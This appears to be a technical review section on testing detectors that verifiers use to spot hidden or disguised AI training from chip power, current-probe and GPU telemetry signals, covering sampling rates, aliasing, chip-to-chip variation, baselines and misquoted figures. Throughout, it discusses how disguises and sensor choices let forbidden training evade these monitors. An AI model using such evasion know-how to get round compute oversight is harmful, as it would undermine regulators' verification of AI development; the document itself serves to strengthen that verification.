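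Differences between chips can make disguised work harder to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the scores on one chip follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Permitted work has a mean score of 0, disguised forbidden work 4 and undisguised forbidden work 8. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches nearly all of the undisguised work and 95% of the disguised work. Now suppose that scores also shift from chip to chip, again with a standard deviation of 1. If the verifier keeps the old threshold, the false-alarm rate rises to 5%. If the verifier raises the threshold to restore the 1% rate, the detector still catches over 99.9% of undisguised work but only 69% of disguised work. A test on undisguised work would hardly reveal this drop.

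### Five sources of variation

| Source | Example | Split that tests it | What a careless split lets the detector learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Another meter, sampling rate or probe position | Fit with one sensor, test with another | The quirks of one probe |
| Path from chip to sensor | Different power supplies or energy storage | Test at an installation absent from the fitting data | How one building's wiring filters the signal |
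| Session | Temperature, software version, background programs | Hold out whole days | On which day each kind of work ran |
| Unit | Manufacturing differences between two chips of one model | Hold out whole chips | On which chip each kind of work ran |
| Hardware model | Memory size, power limit | Hold out every chip of a model | The power and memory levels typical of one model |

Suppose a tester records all the training on a warm Monday and all the inference on a cool Tuesday. Temperature is one of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry, so a classifier could separate the two kinds of work by temperature alone. If the tester then splits the windows at random, both days appear in the fitting and test data, and the classifier looks nearly perfect. Holding out Tuesday doesn't help, because that removes all the inference from the fitting data. The tester has to record every kind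 of work on every day and on every chip, and then hold out whole days or chips.

Windows from a single run leak between the training and test sets even more easily, because neighbouring windows are alike. Rahman and Tajdari's 30-second windows start every 15 seconds, so a random split would have put some of the same readings in both sets. They avoided this by keeping all windows from a run in the same set. Gargiulo and Kulp kept all recordings of an AI model in the same set, and reloaded the model before each run so that the chip's earlier state would not affect the recording. None of these precautions ensures that the detector is tested on recordings from a new day.

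A change of session can also make a signature check look better at detection than it is, because the check might flag training merely for being recorded on a different day. In a control from Kimpson's data, the check flagged only 0.6% of permitted decode windows from a day outside the reference, so a change of day can't explain why it flagged at least 99.9% of disguised training.

A tester can also change several things at once. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026), a paper on extracting secrets from electromagnetic emissions, describes a test in which the chip, oscilloscope, positioning equipment and accessories are all replaced by others of the same type. Such a test is a good guide to performance in real use, but if accuracy drops, the tester has to change the items one at a time to find out which replacement caused it.

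### How often a meter must take a reading

Kimpson and colleagues simulated undisguised training in a data centre and varied the power meter, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Meter | Training detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly 100% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
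| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

The first three rows are an example of aliasing, the effect that makes a wheel in a film seem to turn slowly backwards. A meter that takes *f*ₛ readings a second can't show any frequency above *f*ₛ/2, the Nyquist frequency. A faster rhythm *f* still appears in the readings, but at a false frequency

|*f* − *k* *f*ₛ|,

where *k* is the whole number that brings the result below *f*ₛ/2.

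In the simulation, training steps repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and the detector searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. With two readings a second, the Nyquist frequency is 1 Hz, and a rhythm of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. The detector still finds it because 0.7 Hz is within the search range. With one reading a second, the Nyquist frequency is 0.5 Hz, and a rhythm of 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz, which is outside the search range. At that rate, only rhythms of 0.5–0.7 Hz and 1.3–1.5 Hz appear within the range. They make up 40% of the simulated runs, which is close to the 33% that the detector caught. With one reading every two seconds, the Nyquist frequency is 0.25 Hz, so no rhythm can appear within the search range.

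The minimum of two readings a second applies only because the simulated meter has no anti-alias filter. Such a filter removes frequencies above half the sampling rate before the meter takes its readings. Engineers usually want one, because without it fast interference also appears in the readings as lower frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues note that a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the top of the search range. A verifier who bought a well-filtered meter with two readings a second could miss every rhythm above 1 Hz, which would mean missing the rhythm in half of the simulated runs. A meter specification should therefore cover the filter as well as the sampling rate.

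Averaging causes a different loss. If each reading is the mean over the previous *τ* seconds, a rhythm of frequency *f* keeps only a fraction

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

of its swing. A 1 Hz rhythm keeps 64% with half-second averaging. It keeps nothing with one-second averaging, because every reading then covers one complete rise and fall. Other rhythms partly survive (64% of the swing at 0.5 Hz and 21% at 1.5 Hz), which is probably why detection fell to 32% instead of zero. A meter that reports the average power of each half-second just meets both requirements, and one that reports the average of each second meets neither.

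### Why the required speed differs between detectors

Gargiulo and Kulp took about ten million readings a second and then tested how many they needed. Keeping one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, reduced accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%. At least 98.5% of the power in their AI recordings lies below 20 kHz, and 38,000 readings a second capture nearly all of that range.

Accuracy did not fall steadily as the sampling rate dropped. It was 92.1% with one reading in 128, lower than with one in 256. The slower recordings can't contain more information, so the dip probably comes from how the classifier uses its features. Differences of two or three percentage points between rates are therefore weak evidence about the sensor.

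The test also covers only ordinary recordings and the original forest. The rule added to catch short, hidden parameter updates distinguishes them from idle moments by the share of low frequencies in the signal, since an idle chip gives mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. A digitiser taking 38,000 readings a second can't record that tone properly. A cheaper sensor might therefore keep most of the accuracy on ordinary work but make the added rule unreliable against disguised work.

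Kimpson's digitiser takes 200,000 readings a second and has no anti-alias filter, so signals above half that rate fold into the recording. During training, the folded signal adds at most 0.32% to the recording's variance. On an idle chip, where the current is small, it could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal. Idle windows largely set the study's threshold, so the threshold may partly reflect the digitiser. Kimpson did not try a different digitiser.

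Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works with telemetry read only once a second, a rate at which the data-centre detector failed. It doesn't have to follow individual training steps, because it also uses memory, temperature and utilisation. Its accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.21% with 30-second windows. The required sampling rate therefore depends on the combination of detector and sensor, and another training detector may need a much higher or lower one.

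Faster sampling can make a detector worse. Kosasih's cache-attack detector made no errors when it read the performance counters every 100 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds it missed 43% of attacks, and at 1 millisecond it missed 42.3% and flagged 2.8% of harmless programs. Kosasih attributes this to short intervals, which may cover only one of the moments, present in every program, when cache misses are unusually high or low. The experiment changed both the sampling rate and the amount of activity behind each score. The shorter window is the likelier cause, because adding up ten 10-millisecond readings before scoring would recover the data of the 100-millisecond version.

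### Counters that vary between identical runs

Performance counters are also noisy because running the same program twice can give different counts. According to Kosasih's summary, *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) highlights this variation, called non-determinism, as well as contamination, in which the counts include events from other programs on the same processor core. Variations of only 1 to 5% can be enough to spoil a detector that depends on small differences.

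Even the simplest counts can vary between runs. A fixed program should complete the same number of instructions every time, but *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2021) found that the count varied on x86-64 processors, the type used in most PCs and servers, even under strictly controlled conditions. According to the University of Maine's *Deterministic Performance Counter Work*, this happens because interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to deal with another, add to most counts of completed instructions, and their timing is usually unpredictable.

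*HPCCFA* (2026) uses counters to check that a program has followed its intended path, and still assumes that the number of completed instructions is always the same. That may be true on some processors, but Weaver and colleagues contradict it for x86-64.

A tester can measure this noise by running one permitted program many times, first alone and then beside other programs on the same core. Each processor model needs its own test, because designs define events such as cache misses differently. Kosasih and colleagues concluded that most of the promising results for cache-attack detectors are unlikely to hold in realistic use.

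### Wiring, storage and other rhythms

Power supplies and wiring between a chip and a distant meter can remove much of the training rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this roughly halved detection in the worst cases, which were all at 1.0–1.2 Hz, near the middle of the range of training rhythms. Removing the whole power swing at 0.8 Hz still left detection at 80%, and removing half of it at any frequency they tried lowered detection by at most two percentage points.

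These figures are predictions, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge, and confirming them requires measuring power at the chips and at an outside meter at the same time. A single chip is a poor substitute for a data centre because it never waits for other chips. On one busy A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts.

Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's own power sensor with a plug-in meter on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, each additional watt reported by the GPU matched about 0.97 additional watts at the wall socket, with a typical error of 38 watts, so the sensor was accurate on average. But the meter took only one reading a second, on one computer, so the test provides little evidence about fast rhythms in power use or the wiring of a large building.

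Equipment can also add its own oscillations. On the A100, the power controller produced an oscillation at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This is within the range that the data-centre detector searches, so it could cause false alarms on permitted inference. The risk should shrink as facilities grow, because the combined oscillation of *N* independent controllers grows roughly as √*N*, while the signal from synchronised training grows as *N*. With 10,000 chips, the ratio of the training signal to the controller oscillation is about 100 times what it is with one chip.

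Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could list each facility's known periodic signals and ignore them, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. Unlike physicists, the verifier has an opponent who may learn what is on the list. Each entry would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the detector miss any signal the opponent hides at that frequency.

### Changes from day to day

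Kimpson tested how well a reference from one session works on other days. Each reference consisted of ten windows of decode, spread over about four minutes of one run, and Kimpson repeated the test with runs from three different days. On average, a reference flagged 11% of the remaining windows from its own run and 29% of decode windows from the other days. The chip and probe were the same, and all of the work was permitted, so every flag was a false alarm. Testing only on the rest of the same run would have given a false-alarm rate little more than a third of the rate on other days.

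Part of the increase came from differences in how Kimpson made the recordings. When two runs followed the same protocol two days apart, the reference from each run flagged 22% of the other. That is still twice the average within a run, so a careful protocol reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Recording over several sessions seems to help a lot. Kimpson's full reference flagged five of 850 decode windows from five runs on four days, and each was the first window of its run. Three of those runs were part of the reference, so the fairer figure is the 0.6% from the two test-day runs. The comparison with 29% is loose, because the full reference was also much larger and used a different rule for its threshold. Results for idle windows varied more, with 0.1% flagged on one day and 9% on the next. The decode recordings span five days, so we don't know what happens after months of hot weather,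 software updates and ageing parts.

Some detectors can tolerate drift. Real training runs change speed when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated this by letting the training rhythm drift. Their tracker detected every run when the typical drift was 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler detector, based on finding a peak at a fixed frequency, detected 98% with no drift but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A test with perfectly steady training would have shown almost no difference between the two.

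### Two chips of the same model

Chips of the same model differ electrically. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) explains that small differences in the distances between components change their resistance and capacitance, which changes the signals they give off.

The clearest measurements come from research on recovering encryption keys. *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019) trained a neural network on power recordings from one device. The network's accuracy was at least 99.99% on that device, but averaged 61.98% across 30 devices. Networks trained on other devices did very badly on one of the 30, although a network trained on that device recognised its signals perfectly. A tester who picked five of the 30 devices at random would have had a one-in-six chance of including it.

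These differences affect electromagnetic measurements more than power measurements. *EM-X-DL* (2020) compared the signal-to-noise ratios of the two on seven devices. The ratio, which is the variance of the useful signal divided by the variance of the noise, was about 91 (19.6 decibels) for power and about 2 (3.1 decibels) for electromagnetic emission. The electromagnetic ratio fell sharply as more devices were added, while the power ratio stayed fairly high.

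The position of the probe matters too. Bae and colleagues found the best place to measure each processor core by scanning the chip with the coil at four different angles, which took about ten hours. They say this map is valid for every device with the same chip, and they intend a model of normal behaviour built on one device to be used to monitor many others. But they report tests only on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a single-board computer, at a fixed clock speed, and give no separate result for a second board.

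Some methods partly compensate for differences between devices. According to *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis*, a network trained on 10,000 recordings from each of four devices reached 99.9% accuracy on a device it had never seen. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* cites earlier work in which rescaling every recording to the same mean and spread made attacks transfer much better. The features used by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson have a similar effect because they do not depend on the absolute size of the current. They would cancel a difference in overall signal strength between two chips, but not a difference in signal shape.

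*Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) warns that testing an attack on the device used to develop it can overstate accuracy by an order of magnitude. We shouldn't expect every detector to lose that much accuracy on a new device. Recovering a key depends on tiny differences between data values, and training differs from inference much more than that. But detectors have less margin for disguised training, because some of it already scores close to the threshold.

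Nobody has measured this effect for the current-probe detectors of hidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200 NVL, and so did Kimpson. The cards belonged to the same hosting company and may have been the same card. Together, the two studies cover 18 AI models and more than 20 hours of recordings, but neither compares two H200s. Gargiulo and Kulp say it is not yet established whether their results hold on other devices.

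A signature check can avoid the problem if the verifier records a reference on every monitored chip. Kimpson's reference used about 1.4 hours of recordings, so a facility with 10,000 chips would need about 14,000 chip-hours of recordings, and someone would have to make sure that no training took place during any of them. The verifier could instead share one reference between chips, but this works only if the chips are similar enough.

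It could be dangerous for a verifier to fit the model on one chip and add recordings from many chips only to the threshold set. If permitted work on the other chips scored high, the threshold would rise, as it did when Kimpson added idle recordings to the threshold set alone. The verifier would then miss disguised training, even though false alarms stayed rare.

A useful first experiment would be to run the same permitted and disguised work on several H200s with the same probe, holding out one card at a time.

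### New models of chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested transfer between nine GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 GB.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models | New ordinary runs on the same models | 100% |
| Eight models | The ninth | 99.8–100% |
| One data-centre model | Another data-centre model | Above 90% |
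| One consumer card | Data-centre models | Often below 50% |

When the researchers left out one GPU model at a time, the classifier reached 100% on eight of the nine. For the ninth, the B200, their table gives 99.80% and their text gives 99.4%, but both figures support the same conclusion. The 99.4% may have been copied from the wrong cell, since the table has 99.43% for an H100 in the neighbouring column, where training and testing use the same GPU model.

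A more important question is whether these tests included disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari report the tests in a section on ordinary work and do not say explicitly. They probably left out the disguised runs, which would have made the tests easier. A new GPU model should make the task harder, yet accuracy was higher than the 98.21% of the main classifier, which had trained on all nine models. That main figure covers 1,396 of the study's 1,404 runs, so it must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. The transfer results are therefore best treated as evidence about undisguised training only.

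The results from consumer cards may be poor because a classifier trained on a 6-gigabyte card was not trained on the memory readings that a large data-centre chip produces. For this reason, the two-stage version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend does not use absolute power and memory levels to separate training from inference. They consider transfer from consumer cards irrelevant to governance, since a regulator could train a classifier on data-centre chips. That is reasonable, but a verifier with only one kind of chip should still expect somewhat lower accuracy on others.

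Leaving out one model is also a fairly easy test when close relatives remain in the training data. The classifier tested on the 40 GB A100 had trained on the 80 GB version, and the two H100 models and the H200 belong to one generation. Holding out a whole generation would be harder. The laptop card was the only one of its generation, and the classifier still reached 100% on it, which is encouraging. But all nine models come from NVIDIA, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier works on GPUs from other manufacturers. It also doesn't measure differences between units of the same model. The researchers used machines with up to eight identical GPUs, so they must have recorded several units of some models, but they give no results by unit.

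These transfer tests used new hardware, but the classifier had already seen many of the programs on other GPUs. An operator could use a new chip and a new disguise together, and no published test of these detectors covers that combination.

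## Fair baselines and comparisons between studies

A detection rate of 90% would be a good result if existing methods caught 20% of the same training, and a poor one if a ten-line script caught 89%. A tester can compare a new detector with three things, each of which answers a different question:

- a simple method, which the detector should beat if its extra complexity is worth anything;
- the best rival method, which shows whether a verifier has a reason to switch;
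- a theoretical ceiling, the highest detection rate that any method could reach on the same recordings, which shows whether a better detector would help or only a better sensor.

Arp and colleagues count missing or weak baselines among the common mistakes in security research. They want simple models in every comparison, because a needlessly complex model is more likely to overfit, takes more resources to run and gives attackers more to exploit. Comparing a detector with several near-identical learning models is not a substitute for including a simple one.

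The simplest baseline always guesses the most common class. In Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary data, 510 of the 930 recordings are of training, so always answering "training" would be right 54.8% of the time. That figure is a fairer baseline for their 97% accuracy than the one in three a reader might expect with three classes.

Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple rule from computer architecture, based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. They chose 286 non-training configurations as difficult cases, and 101 fell within the range typical of training, so the rule would raise false alarms on about 35% of the configurations. They also gave the same telemetry features to four standard learning methods.

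| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.21% ± 0.84% |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 98.14% ± 0.78% |
| Support vector machine | 96.19% ± 0.89% |
| Logistic regression | 89.81% ± 0.83% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, makes nearly six times as many errors as the forest, so the more complex model is worth having. The top two methods' accuracies differ by less than a tenth of the spread in either figure, and Rahman and Tajdari say their main findings don't depend on which of the two they use. All four accuracies pool every kind of work, so they don't show which method would best catch an unfamiliar disguise.

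### What has to be equal

A comparison is fair if any difference in the results comes from the detectors. The tester must therefore use the same recordings and the same false-alarm rate for each detector, and tune them with equal effort. Equal tuning is the condition most likely to be violated without anyone noticing. Researchers may spend months tuning their own detector and only a few hours on the rival, which they often have to rebuild from a published description.

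Evaluators should also put equal effort into attacking each detector, but the attacks should usually differ. Running one list of disguises against both detectors can be unfair, because somebody may have designed the list against one of them.

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, shows that borrowed attacks can be misleading. It attacked seven detectors, with full access to each, and found that they generally lacked resistance. It then tested the images made against each detector on the other six. Each set of images had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one of the six. Testing that detector with only the borrowed images would have made it look robust, although images designed against it succeeded much more often.

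Attacks made against one detector worked well against similar ones. Three of the seven detectors use the same underlying image model, CLIP, and images made to fool one of these fooled the others at least 77.6% of the time. Attacks may also transfer between similar side-channel detectors. Kimpson adapted the 25 features of the signature check from those of Gargiulo and Kulp, so a disguise that hides training from one detector may also work against the other. The same disguise might not affect a telemetry classifier that reads memory use.

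*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports a similar problem in malware detectors that were hardened against one of two families of attack and then tested against both, at three false-alarm rates. Hardening against the first family did not reliably help against the second, and hardening against the second gave no protection against the first. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of a model paired with a threat. The ranking of two hardened detectors could therefore reverse if the tester used the other family of attack.

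A shared list of attacks is still a suitable test when the operator doesn't know which detector the verifier has chosen. Results from attacks designed separately for each detector also depend on the attackers' skill, and a team may have better ideas about one detector than about the other. Giving the same people the same time and access for each detector reduces this problem but can't remove it. Still, if the operator can study the detector, only separate attacks measure how well it works against an operator who adapts to it.

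### The data-centre tracker and two simple tests

Kimpson and colleagues compared their detector of hidden training with two methods that look for a rhythm at a fixed frequency, a matched filter and the multitaper F-test. The matched filter divides the tallest peak in the recording's average spectrum by the typical level. The F-test compares the power in a perfectly steady rhythm with the power around it. All three methods searched the same range of frequencies, and the researchers set each threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on simulated permitted work. They then varied how much the training rhythm drifted.

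| Method | No drift | 0.1 Hz | 0.4 Hz | 0.8 Hz | 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Matched filter | 98% | 59% | 23% | Not stated | Not stated |
| F-test | 3% or less | 3% or less | 3% or less | 3% or less | 3% or less |
| Theoretical ceiling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Beating the F-test is no achievement, because the test needs a rhythm that stays in phase for the whole five minutes, and the length of a simulated training step varies randomly even without drift. At 1 Hz, this variation spreads the rhythm over about 0.063 Hz, but the test works only within about 0.027 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues expected the test to fail.

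The F-test shows why the false-alarm rate must be measured. The researchers calculated its threshold from the textbook formula and corrected it for the number of frequencies searched, but the resulting false-alarm rate was still 3.6 to 6 times the intended rate. Using that threshold would have made the F-test look better than it is, because it would have been allowed several times as many false alarms as the tracker.

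The matched filter is a more serious baseline, but two choices probably made it weaker than necessary. First, it divides the recording into 51-second stretches, while the tracker uses 16-second ones. Longer stretches separate nearby frequencies better, which helps with a steady rhythm, but a drifting rhythm can change frequency noticeably within 51 seconds. Second, the filter compares its peak with the typical level across all frequencies up to 10 Hz, while the tracker uses only the range it searches. Simulated inference fluctuates strongly below 4 Hz but much less above it, so including the higher frequencies lowers the typical level. This makes ordinary peaks from inference look tall, which raises the filter's threshold.

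Kimpson and colleagues do not report results for a matched filter with shorter stretches or a local comparison level. Such a filter would still search for a moving rhythm at a fixed frequency, so the tracker would probably do better at large drifts. But part of the gap between 23% and 100% may come from the filter's settings, so the comparison is better evidence that following the rhythm helps than of how much it helps.

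For the disguises, they reported whichever simple test did better at each setting. This slightly favours the simple tests, because a verifier would have to choose one in advance. Over the 46 preset settings, the lowest detection rate was 12% for the simple tests and 45% for the tracker. A stronger disguise they tried afterwards lowered the tracker's rate to 27%, but they report no such extra attack on the simple tests, so comparing 12% with 27% would be unfair to the tracker.

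The study does not fully compare its method with the best rivals. In an appendix, Kimpson and colleagues tested three decision rules using eight features; one rule was a forest modelled on Rahman and Tajdari's. All three separated training from inference perfectly, but these simulations contained one job at a time, with no other work behind the meter, and the researchers did not test the rules on the list of eight disguises. Despite their identical perfect scores on ordinary work, the rules caught 59%, 47% and 100% of training that lacked a shared, steady rhythm.

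### The Neyman–Pearson ceiling

The ceiling in the table comes from a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose a recording can show only four patterns, with these invented probabilities.

| Pattern | If the work is permitted | If it is forbidden | Forbidden ÷ permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| B | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| C | 15% | 20% | 1.3 |
| D | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |

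A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch 70% of the forbidden work by flagging patterns A and B, and no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more. By the theorem, a detector always achieves the highest possible detection rate for a given false-alarm rate if it flags the recordings with the highest ratio of likelihood under forbidden work to likelihood under permitted work.

Nobody can calculate this ratio exactly for the data-centre simulation, because the simulator produces recordings without giving their probabilities. Kimpson and colleagues approximated it from the power at each frequency. For a kind of work with average spectrum *S*, they scored a recording by

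ℓ(*S*) = −Σ [ ln *S*(*f*) + *I*(*f*) / *S*(*f*) ],

where *I*(*f*) is the recording's own power at frequency *f* and the sum covers the range searched. Each term is highest when *S*(*f*) equals *I*(*f*), so a spectrum scores well if it resembles the recording. The method does not know the frequency of the training rhythm. It therefore uses 61 training spectra, one for each of 61 possible frequencies, and averages their likelihoods:

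Λ = ln [ (1/61) Σ e^ℓ(*S*ₘ) ] − ℓ(*S*₀).

*S*ₘ is one of the training spectra and *S*₀ the spectrum of permitted work. A high Λ means that training explains the recording better.

The calculation assumes that the detector knows the exact average spectrum of both kinds of work, which no verifier at a real facility would. It also uses only the spectrum and ignores any other pattern in the recording, so in general a clever detector might beat this approximate "ceiling". No detector could catch more recordings here, because the approximation already caught all of them.

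The result shows that the tracker's 4% of misses at the largest drift are due to the tracker and not the meter, but it applies only to the simulated work. If inference in a real data centre had a rhythm of its own, it would be harder to separate from training and the ceiling would be lower. In the extreme case, where permitted work produces exactly the same power readings as training, the ratio is 1 for every recording and no detector can have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate.

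Kimpson and colleagues calculated the ceiling for drifting training but not for the disguises, where it would be most useful, so we don't know how much of the hidden 73% a better detector could recover. They tried one alternative to the tracker. The tracker scores the single most likely path of the rhythm over time, while the alternative adds up the evidence from all possible paths, which is optimal if the rhythm drifts as the tracker assumes. On fresh recordings, the alternative raised detection from 45% to 61% for one of the two most effective disguises and from 28% to 36% for the other.

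The researchers conclude that most of the hiding survives. That is right for these two disguises, but both had stood out because they worked against the tracker. As with other borrowed attacks, a disguise designed against the alternative detector might push its detection rate below 36%. A detector built around the disguised signal might do better than both the tracker and the alternative.

### A signature check against three classifiers

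Kimpson's November 2026 study compared a signature check with three versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's two-stage forest. All four detectors scored the same recordings, with thresholds set by the same rule. The table shows their results on the hidden training run that most resembled declared work.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Permitted decode flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
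| Signature check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier | Declared work, open training, other kinds of disguise, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | The same, minus all disguised training | 100% | 5.3% |
| Replica | Separate recordings that follow Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The replica classifier does much worse than the signature check in the bottom row, but Kimpson says that this result does not rank the two approaches. The replica had learned from 300 recordings made in other sessions, with differently designed work. Each recording contained a single kind of work, and none came from the 62 runs in the main study. The signature check had learned from the declared work on the GPU it was monitoring. The detectors therefore differ in method, training examples and recording session, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these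 differences. The replica did well on its own kind of recordings, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection) of 0.933, so poor construction alone doesn't explain its result.

A verifier could add the declared work to a classifier's training examples, as in the second row, and the gap then nearly disappears. Without that step, the replica's disadvantage is arguably realistic, which matters for the practical value of the two approaches. A verifier who trains a classifier on its own chips may not have examples of exactly what the operator will declare, while a signature check always has them.

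The remaining differences between the signature check and the classifier are small. Of the 340 windows of permitted decode on the test day, the signature check flagged two and the classifier five. In continuous use, both caught all 188 hidden episodes, but the classifier raised three false alarms on decode and the signature check raised none. If both had the same true rate of false alarms, all three would still come from the classifier one time in eight. Kimpson also took the classifier's window figures from whichever of its five versions flagged the most decode. More importantly, the signature check did as well as the classifier without using any examples of training.

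### The same rule, but not the same threshold

The shared rule, which lets 5% of a set of declared windows score above the threshold, did not work equally well for the detectors. The signature check gives nearly every window a different score, so the rule works as intended. The classifier gave 336 of the 340 declared windows (98.8%) a score of exactly zero. Only four windows scored higher, although the rule allowed 17, so the threshold was zero.

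With a threshold of zero, the classifier flags a window if its first stage labels the window as AI work and at least one of the 500 trees in its second stage labels it as training. Kimpson describes this threshold as fragile. A slight change in the declared work could lead a single tree to change its vote on many windows at once, and the classifier would flag them all. This did not happen on the test day, but that day's results give little indication of how close it came to happening.

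The zero threshold is the classifier's most sensitive setting short of flagging everything, so its 100% detection rate is the best the classifier could show, and the 1.5% of decode it flagged is the worst. To compare the detectors fairly, a tester could report detection rates at equal false-alarm rates measured on new recordings, or print both ROC curves.

Kimpson also checked how closely the rebuilt forest matched the original by testing it on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, reduced to 200,000 readings a second. It was 90.8% accurate with an F1 score of 0.891, while Gargiulo and Kulp had reported 97% and 0.955, so the rebuilt version made about three times as many errors. The lower sampling rate explains only part of this, because Gargiulo and Kulp still got F1 scores of 0.930 and 0.948 when they reduced their recordings to rates on either side of 200,000. Kimpson's smaller set of features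 may account for some of the rest.

This kind of check is useful because it shows that the rival detector was below full strength, so narrowly beating it doesn't show that a detector would beat the original. Because Kimpson tailored no disguise to any of these detectors, the study can't show which would better withstand an operator who had studied that detector.

### Why 43% and 48–88% do not rank two sensors

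The detectors in both earlier studies of hidden training did worst on low-rank training mixed with inference. When this disguise was new to the detector, Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier caught 43% of it and Gargiulo and Kulp's current-probe classifier caught 48–88%. The studies differ in almost everything besides the sensor, so these results don't show that the probe is the better sensor.

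| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine telemetry readings, once a second | Current, about ten million times a second |
| Window | Normally 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Attack | Designed with access to an earlier classifier | Not designed against the detector |
| Figure reported | Mean over three variants | 95% interval over 17 AI models |
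| False-alarm rate | 3.06% for the main classifier | Only the increase from an added rule |

The difference in the attacks alone could explain the gap, but the permitted work also differs. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, "inference" means processing whole prompts without any decode, though decode is a large part of what a real chatbot does.

Rahman and Tajdari's range of 43–87% for the hardest disguises also closely resembles 48–88%, but only by coincidence. The first range runs from the average for one family of disguises to the average for another, while the second gives the uncertainty for a single disguise.

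Gargiulo and Kulp write that the probe's speed allows much shorter windows and "appears to make these evasions substantially more difficult". The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the telemetry classifier was 98.15% accurate with five-second windows too. On the second claim, their own tests on ordinary work showed that accuracy hardly depends on the sampling rate. The rule they added after this disguise evaded detection may need a fast sensor, but Rahman and Tajdari's 43% figure doesn't include a similar fix.

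A fair test would record telemetry and use a probe to measure supply current on the same chip during the same runs. The tester would use the same window length and false-alarm rate for both, and give separate attackers equal time to evade each sensor. This test would not measure one advantage of the probe, which is that the operator's software can't alter its readings.

### A misquoted average

Comparisons between studies also go wrong when a number changes its meaning on the way from one paper to another. An example is the pooled accuracy of 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp give as a mean over held-out disguises, in the second version of their paper, from November 2026. The same sentence gives 42.6% for the hardest of the 20 families, so a plain average of 98.2% is impossible. If the classifier had caught everything in the other 19 families, the mean would be

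(19 × 100% + 42.6%) / 20 = 97.1%.

Rahman and Tajdari's wording may have caused the mistake. They give 98.2% as the accuracy "across the whole corpus", both in their paper and on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web page about it, but later in the paper they write that telemetry detects training "at 98.2% accuracy with leave-one-out adversarial robustness". A hurried reader could easily take that phrase as describing a single result.

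The error favours the rival method, so it was unlikely to be self-serving, but it distorts the comparison. Gargiulo and Kulp's own held-out rates, taken at the midpoint of each interval, average about 92% over their four disguises before the added rule is applied. The probe seems six percentage points worse than telemetry if telemetry's average is taken as 98.2%, and equal to it if the true mean of 92.2% is used. Neither comparison is reliable, because one average covers four disguises and the other covers 20.
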